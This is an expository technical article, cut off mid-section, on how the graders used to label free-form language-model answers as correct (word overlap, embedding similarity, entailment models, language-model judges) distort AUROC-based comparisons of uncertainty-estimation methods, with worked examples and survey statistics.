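# How the grading of free-form answers distorts conclusions about uncertainty methods

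## How an uncertainty method is scored on free-form answers

An uncertainty method gives each of a language model's answers a score that is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Such a score is useful because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones. A system can withhold the answers with the highest scores, pass them to a person, or look up the facts first. Some authors reverse the score and call the method a confidence estimator, so that a high score means the answer is probably right.

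Researchers compare these methods by having a model answer many questions with known answers and checking whether the uncertainty scores are higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Grading multiple-choice answers is trivial, because a program only has to compare letters. Free-form answers are harder to grade, because "Portugal", "It's Portugal" and a full sentence about Portuguese music can all be right. In most published work a program labels the answers right or wrong, and programs make mistakes. The comparison treats these wrong labels as correct, so a method can rank first because of the labels rather than its scores.

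### From a question to a summary number

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested uncertainty methods on chat models such as Meta's LLaMA 2. One of their printed examples shows how an evaluation works. The dataset supplies the question "Of which European country is 'fado' the national music?" and a reference answer, "Portugal", which it lists as correct. The generator, the language model under test, also answers "Portugal". The uncertainty method then produces a score. Here it drew several more answers to the same question and measured how far they differed in meaning. All of them named Portugal, so the score was low. Finally, a procedure called the grader labels the generator's answer correct or wrong, usually by comparing it with the reference answer. In this example, it should label the answer correct.

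The other question asks what the protein STARD10 does. The reference answer is that it transfers lipids. The generator answered that it regulates the mTOR signalling pathway, and three further draws gave three other functions, including cell migration and the breakdown of lipids. The method gave the wrong answer a high uncertainty score, as a good method should. Farquhar and colleagues ran the same steps on 400 test questions from each of five datasets and computed summary statistics from the resulting pairs of score and label.

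In this set-up, the grader labels one answer and the uncertainty score is computed from others. Farquhar and colleagues sampled the graded answer at a low temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the generator chooses words) and ten more at a high temperature for the uncertainty score. The score therefore describes how the generator responds to the question in general, while the label applies only to the graded answer.

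Evaluators can't directly observe how uncertain a generator was, so they compare a method's uncertainty scores with a proxy, such as the correctness of the answers. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) separate three evaluation choices: the target (for instance, whether the answer is correct), the criterion that decides whether an answer meets the target, and the metric that measures how well the scores track the target. Of the 159 papers they surveyed, 146 use correctness as a target. The criterion in those papers is the grader, and Liang and colleagues note that authors often leave it implicit.

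### The scores

A language model writes an answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $L$ for its length in tokens. The simplest scores read only those probabilities, for a single answer. Negative sequence probability multiplies them and flips the sign:

$$-p(y \mid x) = -\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

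Every factor is at most 1, so longer answers tend to get higher uncertainty whatever their content. Three tokens with probability 0.9 each give a score of −0.73. Ten such tokens give −0.35, although the generator was no less sure of any single token. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the tokens:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right)$$

Both answers now score 1.11. Some papers leave out the exponential, which changes the values and leaves their order as it was.

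Length-normalised entropy takes as input the token probabilities of several answers that the generator samples for the same prompt. For $K$ sampled answers, with $L_k$ tokens in the $k$-th, it is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{i=1}^{L_k}\log p\left(y^{(k)}_i \mid y^{(k)}_{<i}, x\right)$$

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret dividing by length as assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on how long an answer is. They point out that this assumption can fail when the goal is to match a short reference answer, because longer answers may then really be more uncertain.

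Token probabilities have another weakness. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning, and an entropy over strings counts the choice between them as uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to avoid this. It sorts the sampled answers into clusters, putting two answers together if each one entails the other, and a smaller language model trained to recognise entailment decides that pair by pair. The probability of a cluster $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and the entropy runs over clusters:

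$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a generator assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two gives clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33. The method needs the sampled answers, their probabilities and the entailment model. Farquhar and colleagues also use a discrete form that replaces $p(c \mid x)$ with the share of samples in each cluster, so it works even when the generator returns only text.

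"Semantic entropy" refers to more than one calculation, so two papers that report it may not have computed the same quantity. The 2023 paper estimates the entropy by averaging $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the clusters it finds. The 2024 paper first rescales the cluster probabilities to sum to one and then weights each cluster by its probability.

P(True) turns the generator on its own output. The prompt lists several sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas", puts forward one of them as a possible answer, and offers the choice between true and false. The confidence is the probability of the token for "true", and the uncertainty score is

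$$1 - p(\text{True} \mid x, y, y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(K)})$$

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022 and found that it works poorly unless the prompt contains solved examples. Farquhar and colleagues include up to 20 such examples, each with its correctness label, so their version takes these labels as input as well as text.

Stated confidence, called verbalised confidence in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026), needs only the generator's text output. A prompt tells the generator to write how sure it is of its answer. If it writes a number $c$ between 0 and 1, the uncertainty score is $1 - c$.

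Probes need the most. A probe is a small classifier that reads a hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer inside the generator computes for a token. In the common version the hidden state $h$ comes from the last token of the answer and the classifier is a logistic regression with weights $w$ and offset $b$:

$$1 - \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting $w$ and $b$ requires answers already labeled for correctness, and those labels usually come from a grader. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* by training two probes, one on labels from a language model grader and one on labels from a word-overlap measure. The choice of grader affects both the training of a probe and its evaluation.

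Later comparisons include two more scores computed from hidden states. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced EigenScore, which takes one hidden-state vector from each of several sampled answers and averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues of their slightly regularised covariance matrix. The score rises as the vectors spread apart. eRank, short for effective rank, estimates how many independent directions a set of hidden states covers by taking the exponential of the entropy of their normalised singular values.

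### AUROC, by hand

These scores live on different scales. Negative sequence probability lies between −1 and 0, perplexity starts at 1, and EigenScore can be any real number. The usual summary number gets around this by looking only at order. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $u$ for the score and $h$ for the true label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong),

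$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_i < u_j \mid h_i = 1,\ h_j = 0)$$

A score that carries no information gets 0.5, and one that puts every correct answer below every wrong one gets 1. (The sentence that defines AUROC in the paper by Kuhn and colleagues has the direction reversed, an evident slip.)

Computing it takes nothing more than counting pairs. Suppose a method has scored six answers, of which A, B and D are correct and C, E and F are wrong:

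| Answer | Uncertainty score | True labels | B mislabelled | D mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | correct | correct | correct |
| B | 0.2 | correct | **wrong** | correct |
| C | 0.4 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| D | 0.5 | correct | correct | **wrong** |
| E | 0.7 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| F | 0.9 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **AUROC** | | 8/9 = 0.89 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/8 = 1.00 |

Three correct and three wrong answers make nine pairs. A and B each score below all three wrong answers. D scores below E and F but above C. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, or 0.89.

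If the grader mislabels B as wrong, perhaps because the answer was right but long-winded, two answers are labelled correct and four wrong, which makes eight pairs. A scores below all four answers labelled wrong, while D scores below E and F but above B and C. Six of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, and AUROC falls to 0.75. If the grader mislabels D instead, A and B both score below everything else and the method looks perfect. The scores are the same in all three columns, but the first error lowered AUROC by 0.14 and the second raised it by 0.11 because the mislabelled answers had different positions in the order of scores.

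What a paper prints as AUROC is therefore an estimate. Santilli and colleagues write it with a hat,

$$\widehat{\text{AUROC}} = P(u_i < u_j \mid \hat{h}_i = 1,\ \hat{h}_j = 0)$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the grader's label in place of the true one. In a test set of several hundred answers a single bad label hardly matters. Graders make many, though, and the table suggests that it matters a good deal which answers they get wrong.

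Because AUROC uses only the order of the confidence scores, it also doesn't measure calibration, meaning whether answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues preferred AUROC for free-form text, arguing that a calibration measure would need the total probability of every way of phrasing the right answer, whereas a generator assigns probabilities to individual strings. Most of the field has made the same choice. Ilia and Aziz found AUROC in 40 of the 67 papers they surveyed. Liang and colleagues found that 81 of the 146 papers on correctness they examined report only ranking metrics, the family that includes AUROC.

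### From word overlap to a model as judge

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models not trained for chat, on two datasets. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions whose reference answers are mostly one or two words long. CoQA is a set of conversational questions about a passage, with somewhat longer reference answers. For TriviaQA, they put ten solved examples into the prompt, which encouraged the generator to give similarly short answers. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer was above 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The cut-off that turns a similarity score into a yes or no is called the grader's threshold.

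In one check, they compared the grader's labels with hand-made labels for 200 answers. The two agreed on 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers. If the CoQA figure held for all of the roughly 8,000 questions in that test, the grader mislabelled the answers to nearly 900 of them.

The other check changed the grader. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.828 and 0.835 under four graders, and that of length-normalised entropy between 0.802 and 0.810, even though the generator's measured accuracy fell from 50.6% to 39.4% under the strictest grader. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that the choice of grader has little effect, apart from exact match on CoQA, which they considered too demanding. The TriviaQA results support this, but the grader mattered more on CoQA. Going from ROUGE-L above 0.3 to exact match lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.767 to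 0.675 and that of length-normalised entropy from 0.753 to 0.673. Semantic entropy stayed ahead, but both scores fell by at least 0.08, and the gap between them shrank from 0.014 to 0.002. The check also covered only two methods, both based on the log-probabilities of sampled answers, so it could not have detected a grader that favours a quite different kind of method.

A year later, Chen and colleagues kept ROUGE-L but raised the threshold to 0.5. They also added a grader that turns the answer and the reference answer into vectors and counts the answer as correct when the vectors' cosine similarity exceeds 0.9.

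Farquhar and colleagues later tested chat models and told them to answer in a brief but complete sentence. The answers averaged 96 characters, and word overlap is not a reliable way to grade answers like these. One sampled answer to the fado question was "Fado is the national music of Portugal". It contains the whole reference answer, but only one of its seven words matches, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.25 and the 2023 grader would have marked it wrong.

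For short-phrase answers, Farquhar and colleagues therefore kept an overlap measure, the F1 score from the SQuAD reading-comprehension benchmark, with a threshold of 0.5. For sentences, they used a judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an answer is correct. They gave GPT-4 the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and asked for a yes or no on whether the two answers mean the same in the context of the question. They chose GPT-4 as the best grader after comparing automatic graders with human judgement.

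With labels from this judge, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of dataset and generator. P(True) reached 0.698, entropy without clustering 0.691 and a hidden-state probe 0.687. Semantic entropy's nine-point lead over P(True) is far wider than any lead in the 2023 tables on graders. However, the answers were longer and the generators were different, as well as the grader, so the two papers cannot show how much of the change is due to the grader.

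### What graders researchers use now

In 2026, Ilia and Aziz of the University of Amsterdam published what they believe is the first broad count of grading practice. They searched titles by keyword in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of natural language processing papers, and found 600 papers from 2020 to March 2026. They read the titles and kept 206, then read the abstracts and methods and kept the 67 that evaluate uncertainty methods on generated text.

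| Grader | Papers (of 67) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 26 | 38.8% |
| Word overlap, such as ROUGE-L | 19 | 28.3% |
| Exact or fuzzy match | 14 | 20.9% |
| Semantic similarity | 11 | 16.4% |
| Human labels | 6 | 9.0% |
| No identifiable grader | 7 | 10.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers use several graders. The use of a judge is recent. In the full list of papers, none of the seven from 2020 to 2022 used one, but one of the four from 2023 did, as did all four from the first months of 2026. Several papers from 2025 still use ROUGE-L, an overlap measure, with a threshold.

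Grading also varies a good deal within each category. Among the overlap papers, the ROUGE threshold ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The judges include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku 3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with its own prompt. Two of these papers can therefore both report AUROC on TriviaQA but use quite different definitions of a correct answer.

Ilia and Aziz found that only 14 of 61 papers with automatic graders (23%) compared the grader with human labels. The 61 include seven papers whose grader they could not identify, and excluding those raises the share to about 26%. The survey covers one archive and relies on keywords in titles, so it may miss work from machine-learning conferences, although Ilia and Aziz report that a smaller look at other venues gave a similar picture. Papers that compare the grader with human labels usually measure only how often the grader is right.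 Ilia and Aziz found that even fewer check whether the grader's labels rank the uncertainty methods in the same order as human labels would.

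## Graders that compare an answer with a reference text

The matching, overlap and similarity graders that Ilia and Aziz counted are all programs that compare the generated answer with the reference answer and return a verdict or a number. Most of them don't receive the question, and none can look up a fact, so a correct answer can fail because the dataset phrases the same fact differently.

Most of the measures are also older than chat models. Researchers designed BLEU for machine translation, ROUGE for summaries and the SQuAD F1 score for reading comprehension. Santilli and colleagues point out that researchers first used these measures on systems trained for the task, whose answers already resembled the dataset's references. A chat model that receives only the question has no examples of that style to follow, so its answers may differ from the references in style. Solved examples in the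 prompt reduce this difference but don't remove it.

### Exact match and shared words

Exact match returns 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 if they are not. Most implementations first lowercase both strings and strip punctuation. Exact match hardly ever accepts a wrong answer, so nearly all its errors are correct answers that it rejects, such as "It's Portugal" when the reference is "Portugal". How many it rejects depends on the dataset. When Kuhn and colleagues graded one set of CoQA answers in several ways, 82.4% counted as correct with ROUGE-L above 0.3, 76.6% with ROUGE-L above 0.5, and only 64.6% with exact match.

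The SQuAD F1 score gives partial credit. It treats each text as a bag of words, ignoring their order, and counts the words that the two bags share. Let the answer have $L$ words (whole words here, not tokens), the reference $m$ words, and let $k$ be the number they share. Precision $P$ is the shared part of the answer, recall $R$ is the shared part of the reference, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

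$$P = \frac{k}{L}, \qquad R = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2k}{L+m}$$

The score lies between 0 and 1. If the dataset has several reference answers, the program keeps the highest score. ROUGE-1 is the same calculation on slightly differently prepared text. For example, the usual SQuAD code drops "a", "an" and "the" before counting.

ROUGE-L differs from ROUGE-1 only in the meaning of $k$, which becomes the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" score 1 on ROUGE-1 because they share all three words, but 0.33 on ROUGE-L because their longest common sequence is a single word.

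In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that most reference answers in the question-answering datasets they used have only one or two words, so word order seldom matters. They attribute the high agreement between variants of ROUGE largely to these short references. In the CoQA results of Kuhn and colleagues, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 give the same accuracy and AUROC to four decimal places. Reporting results under both measures therefore hardly tests whether the results depend on the grader.

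### Long correct answers and short wrong ones

Suppose the reference is one word and the answer contains it. Then $k$ and $m$ are both 1, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{L+1}$$

When the reference is a single word, a correct one-word answer scores 1, a two-word answer 0.67, a three-word answer 0.5 and a five-word answer 0.33. A correct six-word sentence scores 0.286, whatever its other five words are, and fails the customary cut-off of 0.3.

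The same arithmetic gives a length limit for any reference. If the answer contains all $m$ words of the reference in order, its score exceeds a cut-off $t$ only when

$$L < m\left(\frac{2}{t} - 1\right)$$

At 0.3 the answer must be less than 5.67 times as long as the reference, and at 0.5 less than three times as long.

The table shows ROUGE-L scores for eight pairs, calculated by splitting the text at spaces and ignoring punctuation. The second and last pairs come from examples printed by Farquhar and colleagues. The pairs about *Pride and Prejudice*, topographic maps and a television series come from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of methods for detecting false answers. The others are made up.

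| Reference | Answer | True label | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Portugal | correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Portugal | Fado is the national music of Portugal | correct | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | correct | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Relief | Elevation | correct | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 |
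| Barack Obama | Michelle Obama | wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Portugal | Portugal, Spain or Italy | wrong | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| BSkyB's digital service was launched in 1998 | 1 October 1998 | correct | 0.20 | 0.14 |

With F1 and a cut-off of 0.3, the grader gets only the first row right. It rejects four correct answers and accepts three wrong ones. The rows were chosen to show failures, so they can't be used to estimate the grader's overall error rate, but each represents a common type of error.

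The most frequent type of error, according to *The Illusion of Progress*, is rejecting a correct answer because it is long. In the paper's plot of answers from a Mistral model, those over 100 tokens always score below 0.3, whether they are right or wrong. By the inequality, an answer of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, can pass only if it shares at least 14 words with the reference, and few references in trivia datasets are that long.

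Wrong answers can pass when they share a surname, a unit or another ordinary word with the reference. If the answer is "Michelle Obama" and the reference is "Barack Obama", one of the two words in each name matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The same is true of any two-word answer that shares exactly one word with a two-word reference. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 rejects these answers only if the code requires a score above 0.5 rather than at least 0.5. Published papers use both rules.

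In the last row, the length penalty works in the opposite direction. The reference is a full sentence and the answer is only a date, which is more precise than the reference but shares just one word with it. References can also list alternatives. For a question about refineries and power plants, Farquhar and colleagues give the reference "Industrial or heavy civil or heavy engineering". The generator correctly answers that these plants belong to the industrial sector, but its sentence shares only "industrial" with the reference and scores 0.09.

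### Recall and answers that name several candidates

Recall is $k/m$, which doesn't include the length of the answer. The sentence about Jane Austen contains the whole reference, so its recall is 1, and adding another hundred words would leave it at 1. Santilli and colleagues include ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1.0 among their graders, so an answer passes only if it contains every word of the reference, in order.

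However, recall doesn't penalize extra words even when they are further answers. On the fado question, "Portugal, Spain or Italy" has perfect recall, and so does a list of every country in Europe, or the answer "anywhere but Portugal". Santilli and colleagues warn that a generator could exploit recall by giving several wrong answers alongside the right one. Even without any intent to exploit recall, a generator that hedges when it is unsure will produce such lists on exactly the questions where an uncertainty method should give a higher uncertainty score.

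F1 gives limited protection against answers that list several guesses. A list of three countries joined by "or" scores 0.40 and passes a cut-off of 0.3, while the correct seven-word sentence scores 0.25 and fails. The precision term in F1 penalises extra words whether or not they are guesses, and a short list has fewer of them than a full sentence. Recall does not help correct answers that are shorter than their reference, as the date of the BSkyB launch shows. With a cut-off of 1.0, recall is almost as strict as exact match when the reference is long.

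### ROUGE-2 and BLEU on very short texts

ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. BLEU goes further and uses sequences of one, two, three and four words. For each length $n$ it computes $p_n$, the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean and lowers the score if the answer is shorter than the reference:

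$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-m/L}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Both measures make sense for translated sentences or summaries, where matching phrases are evidence of a good text. But Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the implementation widely used in uncertainty evaluation returns zero whenever either text is shorter than the word sequence being matched, which is two words for ROUGE-2 and four for BLEU. "Portugal" against "Portugal" therefore scores zero under both, and every row of the table above scores zero under ROUGE-2.

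Most reference answers in these datasets have only one or two words, so BLEU marks most answers as wrong regardless of their content, and no cut-off can correct that. Ielanskyi and colleagues discovered the problem because ROUGE-2 and BLEU agreed poorly with the other overlap graders but unusually well with each other. They add that BLEU scores are generally low, so the common cut-off of 0.5 is a poor choice even when the texts are long enough.

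### Similarity between embeddings

"Elevation" and "relief" are different words, so every overlap measure gives the pair zero. Embedding graders are meant to solve this. They use a neural network, usually one of the BERT family, to turn words into vectors that point in similar directions when the words have related meanings. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is used as their similarity.

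BERTScore compares the texts token by token. For each token in the answer it finds the most similar token in the reference, and averages these best similarities to get a precision. The same search from the reference's side gives a recall. With $a_i$ for the vectors of the answer's $L$ tokens and $r_j$ for those of the reference's $m$ tokens,

$$P = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\max_j \cos(a_i, r_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i \cos(a_i, r_j)$$

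Papers usually report the F1 of precision and recall. Precision is still an average over the answer's tokens, so words without a counterpart in the reference still lower it, though less sharply than under ROUGE. "23 episodes" also remains a problem, because two numbers in the same position are about as similar in meaning as two different words can be, and the formula doesn't account for the fact that the question asks for exactly that number. Ielanskyi and colleagues also could not compute BERTScore for longer outputs, because the underlying model limits the length of its input.

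BERTScore values also cluster near the top of the scale. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 900 answers from three generators to the same 300 questions. The BERTScore cut-off that best reproduced those labels was 0.84 or 0.85, depending on the generator. Santilli and colleagues did the same with other answers and chose 0.8. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore probably accept almost every answer.

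Sentence-embedding similarity is the cosine between one vector for the whole answer and one for the whole reference, both produced by a model such as SentenceBERT. Each vector has to represent everything in its text, including topic and form, so the vector for "Portugal" can lie some way from that of a correct sentence about Portuguese music. A wrong answer in the same form as the reference can lie closer to it. The choice of cut-off is even less settled here. Santilli and colleagues tried 0.4 as well as the 0.9 that Chen and colleagues had used, and found that agreement with human judgments depended heavily on the value.

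It isn't clear that embeddings improve on counting words. *The Illusion of Progress* compares several graders with the labels of a GPT-4o-mini judge on three datasets. The AUROCs below measure the graders, not an uncertainty method. Each is the probability that a grader gives a higher score to an answer the judge called correct than to one the judge called wrong. SummaC is a grader built from entailment models, and UniEval is a model trained to rate generated text.

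| Grader | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.933 | 0.706 | 0.801 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.682 | 0.627 |

ROUGE-L beats BERTScore in all four columns, and only UniEval beats ROUGE-L, in one column. This is a surprisingly good result for ROUGE in a paper that argues against it. It arises because the comparison uses raw scores without a cut-off. ROUGE-L ranks answers fairly sensibly, and much of the distortion comes from where people then set the cut-off.

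BLEU is the only grader in the table that gets worse on both generators when the prompt contains examples. The four-word minimum would produce this effect, because the examples' very short answers lead the generator to write short answers too.

### Entailment, and why its direction matters

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two texts, a premise followed by a hypothesis. It outputs the probabilities that the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Semantic entropy uses such a model to compare sampled answers with each other. A grader uses it to compare the answer with the reference, and the grader's designer has to decide which of the two is the premise.

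A grader can treat the reference as a premise and count an answer as correct if it follows from that premise. But a reference such as "Portugal" isn't a statement, so nothing follows from it. Kuhn and colleagues had the same problem when clustering answers, since "Paris" alone does not entail that Paris is the capital of France. They solved it by putting the question before both texts. The model's classifications of which answers mean the same then matched hand-made labels for 92.7% of 300 TriviaQA samples.

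Adding the question doesn't help when an answer contains more than the question asked for. "Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon" is true, but the short reference doesn't mention the capital, so the answer doesn't follow from it.

Valjakka and colleagues measured this effect using an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. They took the reference as the premise and labelled an answer wrong if the probability of entailment was below 0.5. Human labellers judged 499 of the 900 answers correct, but the grader rejected 468 of these, while accepting only six wrong answers. Its agreement with people was barely above chance. Lowering the cut-off as far as 0.01 helped only partly, because the grader still rejected 187 correct answers and now accepted 120 wrong ones.

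A better entailment model wouldn't necessarily grade more accurately. This grader applies a criterion that Valjakka and colleagues call reference faithfulness, under which an answer is wrong if it says anything the reference does not support. Their annotators applied factual correctness, under which an answer is wrong only if it contradicts the reference or states something false. A model that applied reference faithfulness perfectly would still reject every answer that adds true details the reference does not support.

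The entailment test can also run in the other direction, with the answer as the premise and the reference as the hypothesis. "Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon" entails "Portugal". A launch on 1 October 1998 entails a launch in 1998, the pair that ROUGE-L could not match in either direction. Listing several answers, the trick that defeats recall, fails here too, because "Portugal, Spain or Italy" does not entail "Portugal". But the test accepts a right answer with a false addition, such as "Portugal, whose capital is Madrid". Accepting that answer is an error if the criterion is factual correctness, though not necessarily under other criteria.

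Requiring entailment both ways, as semantic entropy does when it forms clusters, rejects answers that add false details, but it also again rejects answers that add true ones. For example, Farquhar and colleagues report that the clustering separated answers with the full date of the BSkyB launch from answers with only the year, so the question received a high uncertainty score although all the answers were compatible.

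### The disagreement about AlignScore

AlignScore is a BERT-family model trained on seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification. It reads a source and a second text and scores how consistent the second is with the first. To grade an answer, researchers give it the reference and the answer, usually with a cut-off of 0.5. Santilli and colleagues group AlignScore with language-model judges, while Ielanskyi and colleagues group it with embedding measures.

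In the human evaluation by Santilli and colleagues, AlignScore and a prompted judge agreed with people better than any overlap or embedding grader did. AlignScore's scores did not depend on the length of the answer, and they separated correct from wrong answers widely enough that moving the cut-off made little difference. The annotators had instructions to accept extra detail as long as the meaning stayed the same, so AlignScore must have accepted many elaborations that strict entailment would reject. This may be because it was trained on paraphrase and similarity as well as entailment.

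Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked uncertainty methods under each grader, then grouped the graders by how similar their rankings were. AlignScore always formed its own cluster, separate from both the overlap measures and the judges. They used its smaller "base" model with default settings, and they say that adjustments might well bring it closer to the others.

These findings are partly compatible. Ielanskyi and colleagues had no human labels, and a grader that disagrees with the others may still be right. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L agree almost perfectly because they make the same mistakes. But some conflict remains, since Santilli and colleagues found that the order of methods was fairly stable across AlignScore, the judge and ROUGE-L recall. The two groups used partly overlapping datasets and mostly different generators, so the source of the conflict is unclear. The human comparison is more direct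 evidence, but it covers answers from a single generator, Qwen2.5-7B. It supports using AlignScore on similar short questions after a check against some human labels, but offers little support for wider use.

### Published cut-offs, and why none suits every generator

AUROC needs each answer to be labelled correct or wrong, so anyone who uses a continuous grader has to choose a cut-off. Santilli and colleagues listed the cut-offs used in well-known papers, and Valjakka and colleagues later described the rules used in a partly overlapping group of papers. Two of the papers, by Fadeeva and colleagues (2023) and Vashurin and colleagues (2025), present LM-Polygraph, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods. Duan and colleagues (2024), Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), Yin and colleagues (2024) and Aichberger and colleagues (2025) each introduced an uncertainty method.

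| Grader | Paper | Cut-off listed by Santilli and colleagues | Cut-off given by Valjakka and colleagues or the paper itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | Aichberger and colleagues | 0.1 to 1.0 | |
| ROUGE-L F1 | Kuhn and colleagues | 0.5 | above 0.3; 0.5 as a check |
| ROUGE-L F1 | Fadeeva and colleagues | 0.5 | |
| ROUGE-L F1 | Duan and colleagues | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | Chen and colleagues | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
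| ROUGE-L F1 | Yin and colleagues | not listed | at least 0.5; 0.3 as a check |
| ROUGE-L F1 | Qiu and Miikkulainen | 0.1 to 1.0 | above 0.3 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | Aichberger and colleagues | 0.1 to 1.0 | |
| SQuAD F1 | Farquhar and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| BERTScore F1 | Fadeeva and colleagues | none | |
| Sentence embeddings | Chen and colleagues | 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| Sentence embeddings | Duan and colleagues | not listed | above 0.5 |
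| AlignScore | Vashurin and colleagues | 0.5 | |

Fadeeva and colleagues need no cut-off for BERTScore because their evaluation measure accepts graded scores. Two entries in the list by Santilli and colleagues don't match the original papers. The list gives 0.5 for Kuhn and colleagues, who used 0.3 for their main results, and 0.3 for Farquhar and colleagues, who used 0.5 for short answers. *The Illusion of Progress* applies 0.3 to ROUGE-L and cites Farquhar and colleagues for it, but their overlap grader was SQuAD F1. These slips are small, but they suggest that researchers pass the cut-offs on as conventions instead of choosing them for the answers they grade.

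The ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3 comes from Kuhn and colleagues, and it worked on the short answers they graded. Longer answers lower ROUGE-L scores, and generators differ greatly in how much they write. *The Illusion of Progress* asked models for the briefest possible answers, but they often wrote longer ones. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the judge accepted 39.0% of the answers Mistral gave without examples in its prompt, while the 0.3 cut-off accepted 7.8%. With five examples in the prompt, the judge accepted 35.8% and the cut-off 20.9% for Mistral, compared with 29.2% and 28.1% for a Llama model. The same cut-off accepted nearly as many answers as the judge for Llama with five examples, but a fifth as many for Mistral without examples.

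Two graders can accept the same share of answers and still disagree on which ones are correct. On SQuAD questions, ROUGE-L accepted 22.0% of the answers from Llama with examples and the judge accepted 18.3%, so ROUGE-L must have accepted some answers that the judge rejected.

Valjakka and colleagues tried every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that agreed best with the human labels. For ROUGE-L, the best value was 0.07 for answers from Gemma-2-9B, 0.06 for Llama-3-8B and 0.03 for Mistral-7B, whose answers were longer. All three are below every value in the table of published cut-offs, and far below the usual 0.3 and 0.5. If the reference is one word, a cut-off of 0.07 accepts an answer of up to 27 words that contains that word, and a cut-off of 0.03 accepts one of up to 65. When the researchers chose the cut-off on two thirds of each generator's answers and applied it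 to the rest, the best values hardly changed, so the difference between generators is unlikely to be due to chance.

ROUGE-L is not a good grader even with a cut-off fitted to each generator. The best cut-offs are so low that sharing a single word with the reference is often enough to pass. With them, ROUGE-L rejected only 48 of the 499 correct answers, but it accepted 197 of the 401 wrong ones.

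## Language-model judges and how graders compare with human labels

A language-model judge can avoid many of ROUGE-L's errors because it processes the question, the reference and the answer together. It can treat "elevation" and "relief" as the same feature of a map, and 23 and 24 episodes as different answers. It returns a verdict instead of a similarity score, so it needs no cut-off. But the prompt has to define what counts as a correct answer, and the labels depend heavily on that definition.

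### What a judge reads and returns

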